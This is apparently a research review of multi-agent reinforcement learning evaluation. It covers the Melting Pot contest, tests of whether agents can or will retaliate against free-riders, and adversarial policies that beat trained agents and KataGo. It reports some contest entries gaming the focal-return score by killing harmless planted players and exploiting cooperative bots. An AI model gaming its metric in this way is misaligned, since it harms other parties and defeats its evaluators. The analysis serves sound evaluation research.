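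In Prisoner's Dilemma, MeltingTeam thought the ideal agent would cooperate with its teammates and defect against everyone else, but found it hard to tell the two groups apart from the images. It settled on agents trained purely to cooperate. These agents have no defence against a constant defector, but they made better contest entries than pure defectors because in most cases they earned a higher average focal return.

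The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using a learning algorithm. It watched how the rules performed and fixed their weaknesses one at a time. Trivedi and colleagues think that this worked because the games themselves had easily understood rules, and that trained agents might do better in more complicated games.

### Recognising teammates and removing strangers

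The winning agents opened Territory with a fixed sequence, turning around and firing the beam that claims walls. A neighbour that did not do the same had to be a planted player. The agents also fired the beam when they first saw a player later in the game. Since a teammate had only eight other players to signal to, anyone seen firing it more than eight times was also a planted player.

Once they had identified the strangers, the agents hunted them. They calculated the shortest path to a target, stayed outside its firing range, and took advantage of the delay before it could fire again. The agents of another team, rookie, first painted only the middle of each of the four surrounding walls so that they would recognise each other before trying to take territory from the rest.

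Trivedi and colleagues describe a video in which two trained agents kill the only planted player and then divide the territory between them. If three players had been earning 10 points each and the two survivors split the dead player's share, the focal return would rise from 10 to 15 points per agent. The attack would raise the focal return whether the planted player had been an aggressor or had done nothing.

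Recognition does not have to lead to an attack. In Clean Up, the winning agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the river became cleaners while the rest became harvesters. A cleaner switched to eating when it had seen no waste for a while or when enough other players were in the water. Melting Pot's random draw of agents did not disrupt this division of labour, because the agents assigned roles after the episode began. Leibo and colleagues had expected successful groups to organise themselves this way.

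In one scenario, some trained agents used their ability to recognize each other to get work out of bots that start cleaning when a trained agent does. The agents lined up to identify each other, set the bots to work, and then went off to eat apples. The bots were conditional cooperators, so a high score partly measured how well the agents took advantage of them.

In the contest, teams with high focal returns often left the planted players with low returns. This problem was especially severe among the hand-coded entries.

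### What the organisers learned

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between teammates and planted players. They had not accounted for hand-written policies, and the teams that wrote them found loopholes. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that hand-coded policies overfit to the focal return more than learned ones do.

They also concluded that they should have ranked entries game by game. The top two teams did extremely well in some games and very badly in others. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the winning agents preferred to gather defection items and didn't try to tell teammates from strangers. Their entry did worst in this game of the eight that Trivedi and colleagues profiled.

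Averaging makes such a result possible because scores have no upper limit. An entry that scores 3 in one game and 0.5 in the other three averages 1.125, which beats an entry that scores 1.1 in all four. Weak baselines make very high scores easier to reach. If the worst baseline earned 10 points in a scenario and the best earned 12, an entry that earned 16 would score 3. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the held-out scenarios also resembled the public ones too closely, which would have rewarded agents tuned to particular games.

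They also recommended using several measures of social welfare, so that an entry could not win by doing well at other players' expense. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later supported this concern, finding that the leading entries were more likely than others to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial abilities.

The ranking was not due to chance. When the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of each entry's episodes and averaged the rest, the order stayed the same, though the scores were closer together. The contest measured focal return reliably, so better statistics would not have solved the problem.

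### The case for focal return

Leibo and colleagues chose focal return because they wanted a clear measure for comparing learning algorithms across very different games. The obvious alternative, the total return of all players, is always zero in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Focal return means the same thing in every game. It also leaves open how agents should respond to a defector, which is useful because the best response differs between games.

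Total return would not have revealed the attacks in Territory either, because the total stays at 30 when two agents kill a third and share its 10 points. The harm is visible only in the planted player's own return.

But the contest undermines the assumption, stated in the announcement, that agents must cooperate to earn a high focal return. Trivedi and colleagues' formal definition is weaker. They chose scenarios in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting everyone's welfare. The agent may have other ways to achieve them, and a team competing for a prize has a strong incentive to look for these.

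The defence of focal return therefore holds for its original purpose, which was to rank algorithms over a whole suite. A defector test measures how agents behave in one social dilemma. Its measure does not need to work in purely competitive games too, so the main argument against adding the bots' return does not apply.

In the next contest in the series, which used language-model agents, Smith and colleagues rescaled results by the lowest and highest scores that each scenario's rules allowed, so a weak reference agent could no longer distort them. They also compared several ranking methods, which agreed on the top three agents, and had the leading entries play each other.

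These changes solve only part of the problem. An agent with an uncooperative partner may be unable to reach the theoretical maximum, so it can respond as well as possible and still get a low score. Overfitting may also have persisted, since several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the development scenarios than in the final ones.

### What to record besides the score

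Suppose two trained agents and one planted visitor share a resource worth 30 points over an episode. A cooperative visitor takes 10 points, and a greedy one takes 20 if nobody stops it. The table lists each trained agent's points, then the visitor's.

| How the trained agents behave | With a greedy visitor | With a cooperative visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate every visitor | 5, 20 | 10, 10 |
| Remove a visitor once it has taken too much | 13, 4 | 10, 10 |
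| Remove every visitor immediately | 15, 0 | 15, 0 |

The agents that remove everyone have the highest focal return in both columns. With the greedy visitor, they each score 2 points more than the agents that wait for evidence. A contest scored on focal return would favour them even if every scenario contained a defector.

A report should give the visitor's return beside the score. In the first column, the return distinguishes agents that let themselves be exploited from those that act against the visitor. It cannot distinguish justified removal from an indiscriminate attack, since a greedy visitor does badly in both cases. Some of the planted players in the contest were aggressors, so a planted player's low return is not always evidence of antisocial behaviour towards it.

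Replacing the defector with a cooperative bot settles that question. The agents in the second row let the cooperative bot earn its 10 points, while those in the third row leave it with nothing. The contest already included scenarios that allow this comparison. In Territory, one public scenario adds an aggressor to a group of trained agents, and another adds a bot that does nothing. An entry that removes both bots is not responding to aggression, but averaging scores over all the scenarios hides this.

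Recording who did the work also helps in a public goods game. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) measures the agents' total reward, how much labour they put into the public good, and how equally they share each. A test with a planted free-rider would need these figures for the trained agents alone, because including the idle free-rider would make an even division of labour among the rest look uneven.

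Finally, a report should give the time of each response and of whatever came before it. The winning agents in Territory identified strangers from their opening moves, before most strangers could have done any harm, so an attack at that point was not retaliation. Another team, monkey_king, wrote agents that both retaliated and attacked unprovoked. Between steps 35 and 100, they repainted a neighbour's walls if the neighbour had painted theirs, and removed players that broke into their room. From step 200, they invaded the room above if most of its walls were unclaimed, whether or not anyone there had provoked them. Points from defending a room and from invading one go into the same total, so separating them requires a record of when each move happened.

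## Inability or disposition when an agent fails to retaliate

A complete record of an episode can show that an agent never acted against a free-rider, but not why. Mukobi and colleagues found that most of their language-model agents in Welfare Diplomacy were highly exploitable, but agents that couldn't punish an exploiter might have left the same record as agents that could but didn't. The difference matters for predicting behavior, because an agent that can retaliate may start when retaliating requires less sacrifice, while one that can't will stay exploitable whatever the incentives.

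### Capability and disposition

A capability is what an agent can do given enough incentive. A disposition is what it would do across a stated range of circumstances, including ones that have not arisen. Researchers who test language models usually say "propensity" instead of "disposition". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. An agent disposed to zap free-riders on sight must be able to hit them, but an agent with that ability may still not use it.

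Psychologists draw a related distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Poor hand control could explain this just as well. In a test that needs no hand control, infants stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a real inability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, and he still failed to learn its grammar.

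Testers can also credit an agent with an ability it lacks. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that picks every word fragment at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but it has hardly any capabilities, so an ability requires reliable success. They add that the success must not be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is no evidence that the model can add. Likewise, an agent that fires constantly across the entrance to a room will hit free-riders without aiming at them, so the hits are no evidence that it can target them.

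### One harvester, five explanations

Suppose an experimenter trains a group of agents in Commons Harvest Open, freezes their policies, and replaces one of them with a free-rider. One of the remaining agents always leaves three apples in a patch so that the eaten ones grow back. The free-rider eats all three. The trained agent has a working beam and is close enough to use it, but it walks to another patch and keeps harvesting with the same restraint. At least five explanations are consistent with its failure to retaliate.

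| Explanation | What is going on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor aim | The agent cannot point or time the beam well enough to hit a moving player | Reward hits directly and measure accuracy |
| Missing identity | It does not see or remember who took the apples | Mark the free-rider visibly |
| Missing connection | Its network registers who took the apples but does not link that player with the lost reward | Read the free-rider's identity from the network's internal state |
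| Cost | Retaliation would cost the agent more than it returned | Make punishment free, or plant a bot that reforms |
| Unused ability | The agent could retaliate at a profit but does not | Train it briefly and see how fast retaliation appears |

The same agent can fail to retaliate for more than one reason. In the Melting Pot contest, the team called rookie reported that it had neglected the direction players were facing, which weakened its agents' attacks. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team had also swapped two colours by mistake, so its agents could not reliably tell what their opponents were doing. The team discovered the swap on the last day. An observer could not have distinguished these two faults from the scores alone.

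### Aim

To test whether an agent can aim, the experimenter copies it, trains the copy with a bonus for each hit on the free-rider, and records the share of shots that hit. The bonus gives the copy an incentive to hit, so if its accuracy stays low despite long training, that suggests inability. If the copy hits often from the start, poor aim cannot explain why the original did not shoot.

The experimenter needs a realistic standard for "often". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. An experimenter could make a similar mistake by comparing an agent's accuracy with perfect aim. A better comparison is a bot trained specifically to zap, with the same narrow view of the map. If that bot hits 65% of the time, an accuracy of 60% is not poor.

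If accuracy starts low and then rises, the test is inconclusive, because the bonus may have taught the copy to aim. The experimenter could instead make aiming easier for the frozen original, for instance by having the free-rider stand still in front of it. If the agent still doesn't fire, something other than poor aim must be the cause.

### Identity and connection

If the free-rider is marked, say with a bright square, the agent doesn't have to remember what that player did. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing models that handle both images and text, suggests a good design. For a task that depends on an earlier step, it compares a model's performance with no help on that step, with the right answer to it, and with a wrong one. For the harvester, this means one set of episodes with no marker, one with the marker on the free-rider, and one with the marker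 on a restrained player. If the agent zaps the marked player in both of the last two sets, it is following the marker regardless of what that player did.

However, a frozen gridworld agent may ignore the marker because it has never seen one. Training agents from the start with a marker that appears after overharvesting would solve this problem, but the experimenter would then be testing different agents. The test is simpler with a language model, because the experimenter can state in the prompt who took the last apple.

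The agent's network may already encode which player was the free-rider, even if the agent doesn't act on it. To find out, the experimenter varies the free-rider's position across many episodes and saves the network's activity shortly after the theft, when the free-rider is out of the harvester's view. Otherwise, the probe described next may rely on the current image instead of the agent's memory. The experimenter then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity which player was the free-rider. In a seven-player game the harvester has six companions, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Repeating the test at longer delays would show how soon the information fades.

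Even when a probe can read a player's identity from the network, that information may be a by-product with no effect on the agent's actions, or the network may use it for something else, such as avoiding collisions. The value estimate gives better evidence of whether the network links the free-rider with the loss. Agents trained with methods such as A3C learn to predict their own future reward, and the experimenter can compare this prediction when the free-rider approaches a patch and when a restrained player approaches from the same place. If the prediction drops only for the free-rider, the network has linked that player with the loss. But the prediction and the choice of action are separate outputs, so the link may still not influence what the agent does.

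### Cost

Whether retaliation is worthwhile depends on whose reward is counted. The patch described earlier yields about 50 apples in 1,000 steps if three apples always remain, so with 500 steps left it would yield about 25. Suppose the harvester and four other trained agents would share these equally, and the free-rider will destroy the patch unless somebody stops it. Each hit removes the free-rider for 50 steps but takes time in which the harvester could have eaten one apple elsewhere.

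| Situation | Hits needed | Harvester's own net gain | Five agents' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The free-rider always comes back | 10 | −5 | +15 |
| The free-rider leaves the patch alone after two hits | 2 | +3 | +23 |
| Hits cost nothing | 10 | +5 | +25 |

An agent trained on its own reward earns more by not retaliating against the constant free-rider. That isn't true of an agent trained on the group's average reward, so if that agent fails to retaliate, the reward it would lose by punishing is a poor explanation. Retaliation increases either kind of reward against the bot that reforms, or when punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's reward.

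Changing the payoffs will not change how a frozen gridworld policy behaves if the agent can't observe the change, because training has already fixed how it responds to what it observes. For example, an agent that never fires can't distinguish a bot that reforms after two hits from any other free-rider. The experimenter has to make a change the agent can perceive, such as adding a free-rider it can reach without a detour, or let the agent learn. A language model can read about the new cost in its instructions. If it then retaliates, cost was probably the obstacle, although the model may also have inferred from the instructions that the experimenter wanted retaliation.

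### Brief retraining

If none of this produces retaliation, the experimenter can train a copy of the agent alongside the free-rider, using its ordinary points as the reward. At intervals, they freeze the copy and count how often it zaps the free-rider and how often it zaps a restrained player in the same position. If the copy starts retaliating within a few episodes, that suggests the original agent already had most of what retaliation requires.

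Retraining an agent to retaliate does not prove that it already had the ability, because training can create one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns language models, calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that standard, successful retraining cannot distinguish a latent capability from an absent one.

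The experimenter can compare the original agent with one that learned the game with its beam switched off and with an untrained network, giving all three the same retraining. Suppose the original agent needs 50 episodes to start hitting free-riders reliably, the agent trained without a beam needs 400, and the untrained network needs 5,000. The difference between 400 and 5,000 reflects general skills such as seeing and moving, but the original agent's lead over the agent trained without a beam is evidence that it had already learned something about using the beam.

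Slow learning is also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that an agent has tried, so an agent with excellent aim that almost never fires provides few shots to reinforce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, sorts tasks into those a model has effectively no chance of solving, those it solves reliably, and those in between, which form the frontier of its learning. Before any retraining, the experimenter should count how often the frozen harvester zaps the free-rider without prompting. This takes many trials, because an agent that zaps on one opportunity in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of never zapping in 3,000.

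The contest team Tess-v1 rewarded its agents in Allelopathic Harvest for planting red berries and for zapping players that planted other colours. Eventually no player planted any other colour, and the team reported that "the agent forgets the value of zapping". It responded by training with more agents that moved at random. Before that change, an observer could not have told from the agents' peaceful play whether they had also lost the ability to aim. If such agents relearn zapping much faster than they first learned it, some of the skill probably survived.

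The next table gives the result to expect from each test if the harvester has only one of the five problems.

| Explanation | Hits when rewarded for hits | Retaliates when the free-rider is marked | Probe finds the identity | Retaliates when it pays more | Learns quickly from ordinary points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor aim | Rarely at first | No | Yes | No | No |
| Missing identity | Yes, but not only the free-rider | Yes | No | No | No |
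| Missing connection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No, while retaliation loses points |
| Unused ability | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, if it sometimes fires |

No two explanations have the same row in the table, but the rows for a missing connection and an unused ability differ only in the last column, where the evidence is weakest. The value estimate is therefore the most useful addition to the five tests.

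### The contest's capability profiles

These tests require access to the agents, and some require retraining them. Trivedi and colleagues, who organised the Melting Pot contest, tried to infer abilities from scores alone. They labelled each scenario with its demands, including whether it required "defense" strategies, and then estimated how well each of eight entries coped with each demand.

Their method, the measurement layout, comes from *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023). An agent that fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be bad at getting round walls. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely. A layout makes many such inferences at once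 by linking the features of each task to a profile of the agent.

The contest's layout has eight abilities, one for each of the four games and one each for resident scenarios, visitor scenarios, defence and flexibility. It predicts an entry's score as

score = ε × σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × … × σ(a₈ − d₈),

where a is an ability, d is the scenario's matching demand, ε is a noise term, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An ability 2 units above the demand contributes a factor of 0.88, and an ability 2 units below it contributes 0.12. Because the factors multiply, one serious weakness lowers the whole score. The computer searches for the abilities that best explain an entry's results.

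To check the profiles, the organisers held back a tenth of the scenarios and predicted scores for them on a scale from 0 to 1. They report these average squared errors.

| Method | Average squared error | Typical error in a score |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's average score elsewhere | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Measurement layout | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Uninterpretable model | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The uninterpretable model combines many decision trees and gives no profile. The figures listed for the eight entries actually average 0.055, 0.026 and 0.013, which leaves the order unchanged. The layout cut the error from 0.120 to 0.012 for one entry but made no difference for another. With 51 scenarios per entry, each check covered only about five, though the organisers repeated it three times.

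The layout thus partly reflects where entries do well, but its success doesn't support calling the quantity "ability". The equation and every prediction would have been the same if the organisers had called it "willingness to defend".

Returns alone cannot show whether an agent is unable to retaliate or not disposed to. Suppose one agent fires on 10% of its opportunities and hits with 90% of its shots, while another fires on 90% and hits with 10%. Both hit the free-rider on 9% of their opportunities, so if missed shots carry no penalty, their returns will be about the same and so will their estimated defence ability. Scenarios with a stationary free-rider would distinguish them, because the second agent would improve greatly and the first hardly at all. A layout could use that difference if its labels included how hard the target is to hit, but the contest's single label for defence does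 not include this.

The winning entry did worst of the eight in Prisoner's Dilemma. Its programmers had the agents prefer defection items but collect cooperation items when no defection items were in view. The agents could gather what cooperation requires, so their low "ability" partly measures a preference. The entry's high defence ability should also be interpreted cautiously, since in Territory its agents also attacked strangers that had done nothing.

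Burden and colleagues found a related weakness in a blind test. One team created 30 artificial agents with known strengths, and another tried to work out those strengths from their test results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout had no term for the type of task, so the agent's failures on other tasks counted as evidence that it lacked the ability. A harvester that zaps attackers but not free-riders could get a low defence score for the same reason.

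The general method does have room for preferences. Burden and colleagues include biases in an agent's profile, and in one test they estimated each agent's preference for turning left or right. The contest's layout has no such term. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a form that would suit retaliation. More ability never hurts, but an agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, so they give each task a band from l to u:

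P(success) = A σ(k(θ − l)) σ(k(u − θ)),

where θ is the agent's propensity, k sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the peak to 1. An agent that punishes too little loses the patch, and one that punishes too much wastes time and hits cooperators. Removing the upper limit turns the equation back into an ordinary model of ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used very easy questions to keep ability out of their measurements. A model that picks a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $200 presumably has a preference for red, because comparing the amounts takes almost no skill. Adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the gain on familiar benchmarks was negligible. They expect propensities to matter more in social settings but have not tested this. Llama 3.2 stayed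 cautious about answering beyond its knowledge even when prompts encouraged it to be less cautious, and they could not say whether it resisted the prompts or was unable to follow them.

### Whether a fixed policy has unused abilities

A sceptic can object that the distinction between inability and disposition has little content once an agent is frozen. A frozen network assigns a fixed probability to each action, given what it has observed. If the harvester fires with a probability close to zero in some situation, there is nothing more to say about it there. The definition of capability includes sufficient incentive, but rewards influence a gridworld policy only through training, which produces a different policy. On this view, a full list of what the policy does in every situation would describe its disposition completely, with no separate ability left to describe.

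Melting Pot's puppets, in which a short script sets the network's goal, are a counterexample. If the network has learned to zap but the script never selects that goal, the puppet never retaliates, yet changing one line of the script would make it zap accurately without any change to the network. A language model's prompt can similarly leave some of its abilities unused while its weights stay fixed. GPT-4, for instance, forgave a single defection only when the researchers had told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

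The sceptic can reply that the script and the prompt are part of the policy. Harding and Sharadin treat this as a matter of convention. They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and count prompts as test conditions, but they allow that anything held fixed in every test may count as part of the model. A claim about ability therefore has to specify what is held fixed. The puppet's network has an unused ability to zap, which the network and script together lack.

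An ordinary gridworld agent has no goal input or prompt, so evidence of an unused ability has to come from its behaviour in other situations. If the harvester hits players that attack it but ignores free-riders, the frozen policy already has the skill, and free-riding does not trigger it. This supports the prediction that a little training would redirect the beam. The evidence must show that the agent is aiming, because an experimenter who searched long enough could probably find some strange image that makes it fire, and an occasional shot would hit. Moving the free-rider and checking whether the shots follow it would rule out such coincidences.

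If the harvester hits nobody in any situation the experimenter can devise, the sceptic's position is much stronger. The agent may still quickly learn to retaliate, but that would only show that its weights are a good starting point for training. This matters much more if the agent will keep learning after the test than if its weights will stay frozen.

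## From a test result to a claim about disposition

Suppose a trained agent in Commons Harvest Open zaps a planted free-rider whenever it comes near a patch of apples, and the experimenters conclude that the agent is disposed to punish free-riding. Their argument needs four premises.

1. The agent zapped this bot.
2. It did so because the bot was overharvesting, not because of something else about the bot.
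3. It would zap other free-riders too.
4. It would still do so outside the test.

A recording can show that the agent zapped the bot. The other premises are about what would happen with a different bot or in different circumstances, so testing them requires further experiments.

### Which agent responded

Even the first premise can be unclear, because researchers often report averages over several agents. In Melting Pot, the tester draws the focal players at random from a trained group. If that group zaps a free-rider half the times the free-rider approaches, every member may zap half the time, or half the members may always zap while the rest never do. "The agents sometimes punish" is accurate only in the first case, since in the second each agent either always punishes or never does.

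Universalization mode, which fills a game with copies of one agent, can expose such differences. Leibo and colleagues found that, in a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, OPRE agents did well with each other and with bots but badly with copies of themselves. Some had learned specialised roles that depended on other members of their group. An experimenter could plant a free-rider among copies of one agent, then repeat the test for each member of the group.

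Training runs also differ, even with the same algorithm and game. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, gives a clear example from a game in which six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims one unit of a resource or yields it. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction c goes to waste and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, the game gives it to whoever has received the least so far. Savcı freezes a trained team, adds a defector and calculates a free-ride factor:

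ρ = (defectors' share of the resource delivered) / (defectors' share of the players).

A lone defector among six players scores 1 if it gets a sixth of the resource and 6 if it gets everything.

With c at 0.5, teams trained by a fairness method called FEN learned one of two behaviors, so an average over the runs would not describe either kind of team. Most learned to yield, and the defector took nearly everything (ρ of about 5.9). A minority learned to claim at every step, which held the defector to its fair share but wasted half the resource when no defector was present.

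Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents show a similar split. In the bargaining game without messages, they averaged 109.8 points with agents of the same kind, while greedy agents averaged 82.5. Two of the eight training runs turned greedy. If those two also scored 82.5, the other six must have averaged about 119.

The proportion of training runs that produce a reciprocator is a useful result for researchers who want to assess the training method. But anyone who plans to use one of the trained agents has to test that particular agent.

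### Defection or novelty

A planted defector usually differs from the agent's training partners in more ways than defecting. It may move oddly, stand in unusual places or fire its beam more often, so an agent that attacks every unfamiliar player would produce the same record as one that punishes free-riding.

The novelty control replaces the defector with an unfamiliar cooperator. If the response disappears, unfamiliarity alone did not cause it. The cooperator should come from outside the agent's training group, so that it is as unfamiliar as the defector was. A fuller control also includes a familiar free-rider, which the experimenter can make by briefly retraining one of the agent's old partners to overharvest. The invented figures below show how often two agents would zap each kind of co-player per 100 approaches.

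| Co-player | Agent that punishes free-riding | Agent that attacks strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, restrained | 2 | 2 |
| Familiar, free-riding | 60 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar, restrained | 2 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar, free-riding | 60 | 60 |

An experimenter who compared only the top and bottom rows could not tell the two agents apart. Real results may fall between those of the two agents. If an agent zapped the unfamiliar cooperator 40 times and the unfamiliar free-rider 60 times, free-riding would account for only 20 of those 60 zaps.

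The protocol Smith and colleagues describe for language-model agents allows part of this comparison. A resident scenario can add either cooperative or uncooperative strangers to a majority of tested agents. Testing with each kind in the same game varies the strangers' behaviour while keeping their unfamiliarity roughly constant.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used a related control in contests between simulated robots. The researchers trained opponents to beat a player that was no longer learning, and some of these opponents won by lying on the ground in contorted positions. The researchers also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move, to find out whether any strange opponent would have the same effect. These won less than 1% of the time in the sumo games and in a game where one robot tries to block another. In a penalty shoot-out,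 however, they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so a trained opponent's win there was much weaker evidence that it had learned a special trick.

They then showed the frozen player a fixed, typical position for its opponent instead of the real one. In the blocking game, the player lost 86% of episodes when it could see the trained opponent and won 99% when it could not. Seeing the opponent's body evidently caused the losses. A defector test could likewise change what an agent sees of the bot without changing the bot's effect on the apples.

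Even an agent that ignores unfamiliar cooperators may be responding to the loss of apples, whoever took them. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained, for instance, first learned to zap each other when apples were scarce. To test for this, the experimenter can record which apples the free-rider eats and when. In a second set of episodes, the game deletes those apples at the same moments while a restrained bot stands nearby. An agent that zaps the restrained bot as often as it zapped the free-rider is responding to scarcity.

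### Number, timing and subtlety

A bot that overharvests from the first step to the last is only one kind of free-rider. To support the claim that the trained agents would respond the same way to other kinds, the experimenter has to vary how many free-riders there are, when they start overharvesting and how much they take.

Savcı varied the number of defectors facing teams trained with a method called CAN. Each agent's policy uses how often every player has claimed the resource and how much each has received, and it trains against a growing pool of learned exploiters. One version trained with up to four defectors among six players. The table shows how this version performed against newly trained defectors when contested claims wasted 90% of the resource.

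| Defectors | Free-ride factor | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2 |

Savcı attributes the fall to additional defectors leaving fewer cooperators to exploit. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, since its ceiling drops as the defectors' fair share grows. But a lone defector also gained the most relative to what was possible. The factor rose 12% of the way from 1 to its ceiling with one defector, 2.5% with two, and not at all with three.

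A lone defector also becomes harder to detect in a larger team. When Savcı moved a policy trained in teams of six to a team of 24, a single defector's factor reached 8.8. In a team of 48, the cooperators hardly reacted to a lone defector for about 30 steps. The same policy coped well when one player in six was a defector, and the factor fell from 2.5 in a team of six to 1.5 in a team of 48.

A defector can gain a lot from even a short delay. Suppose a team of six takes five steps to react, and contested claims again waste 90%. The defector collects five whole units, and the remaining 95 steps deliver only 9.5 units in total. The defector ends with more than a third of everything delivered, even if it gets none of the contested units.

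Defectors can also exploit the end of an episode. Against CAN teams, the trained exploiter claimed almost nothing for the first three-quarters of the game, then claimed on about 65% of the remaining steps. By then, the cooperators had little time left to punish it. An experimenter who planted only a constant defector would have missed this weakness.

To test subtlety, the experimenter can make the bot defect less and less often until the agent stops responding to the defections. The three factors may interact. For example, an agent that catches a blatant defector late in the game and a subtle one early may still miss a subtle one late. Testing three levels of each factor takes 27 combinations, or 540 episodes at 20 episodes per combination. That is a small number of episodes for a gridworld, but running them with a large language model is expensive.

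### Fixed defectors and adaptive exploiters

Savcı's results show that an exploiter trained against the agents is not necessarily a harder test than a bot that always defects. The table gives a lone defector's free-ride factor against CAN teams.

| Fraction wasted when agents contest | Trained exploiter | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
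| 0.9 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

The columns come from different sets of training runs, but trained exploiters did about equally well against both sets. Savcı concludes that the teams deter defectors that respond to punishment but remain vulnerable to one that ignores it. Punishment is also hard to sustain when waste is high. With 90% wasted, a cooperator that contests a lone defector's claim receives only 0.05 units.

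These figures are shares, however, and a large share of a small total may be worth little. At the highest level of waste, the team and its trained exploiter together received about 96 of the 100 units, so the exploiter's 20% share came to about 19 units. The constant defector took about 66%, so it earned more than the exploiter only if the players received more than about 29 units in total. It may therefore have reduced the others' earnings far more than the exploiter did without earning more itself. An experimenter who wants to know both how tempting defection is and how much harm it can do should use both kinds of defector and report amounts as well as shares.

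### Robust until someone trains against them

The players that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps and could beat a range of opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps. In the blocking game, the trained attacker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. Further training protected the player from that attacker. But when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new attacker that beat the retrained player, this time by physically blocking it.

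Greater skill does not remove the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attackers. One attacker got KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, a second attacker learned to make KataGo lose a large ring of stones.

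KataGo's developer later trained the program on positions from such attacks, which made the attack less reliable but did not stop it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that its new attackers still won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. Another attacker won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched far more positions per move.

In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so any attacker that wins has exposed a weakness. Gleave and colleagues chose them partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game. Collaborative games also require a more careful choice of the attacker's goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes how an attacker rewarded for its partners' failure learns to sabotage the shared task, which reveals little about the partners. To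 prevent this, it allows only behaviour that would be the best response to some possible partner. An exploiter rewarded with its own points, as in the experiments by Savcı and by Piche and colleagues, has no such reason to sabotage the task.

Several attackers can also use tactics that a single attacker cannot. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts one member of a team and then the teammates that respond to help it. Teams that had learned to withstand attacks on single agents were vulnerable to it. The attack interferes with the agents themselves and does not plant a defector among them, but free-riders could use a similar tactic, with one drawing the guards away from a patch of apples while another empties it.

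An agent may be disposed to punish ordinary free-riders even if some bizarre sequence of movements would confuse it, just as most of Gleave and colleagues' players withstood opponents that were merely strange. A defender of the original claim can therefore reply that it did not cover every possible opponent. This reply is fair if the agent will meet only ordinary free-riders, but much weaker if other people can obtain a copy of the agent and train against it, as Piche and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-120B.

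### The argument from many scenarios

Melting Pot's designers answer the worry about other defectors more broadly. They hold that many scenarios together can support a general claim that one scenario cannot, provided the agents have not met the bots before. Leibo and colleagues compare their bots to the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers keep those test images out of training so that they can measure how well an image classifier handles new pictures. The first release of Melting Pot had over 80 scenarios, and the second has over 250. Agapiou and colleagues argue that without such tests, researchers may mistake agents' growing adaptation to each other for progress.

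Testing an agent in more scenarios does help. If an agent fails to respond properly in a fifth of the situations it might face, it has a 33% chance of passing five scenarios drawn at random from all the situations it might face, but only a 4% chance of passing 14. This calculation assumes a random draw, but designers choose scenarios that they can think of and build, and an exploiter looks for the situations they missed.

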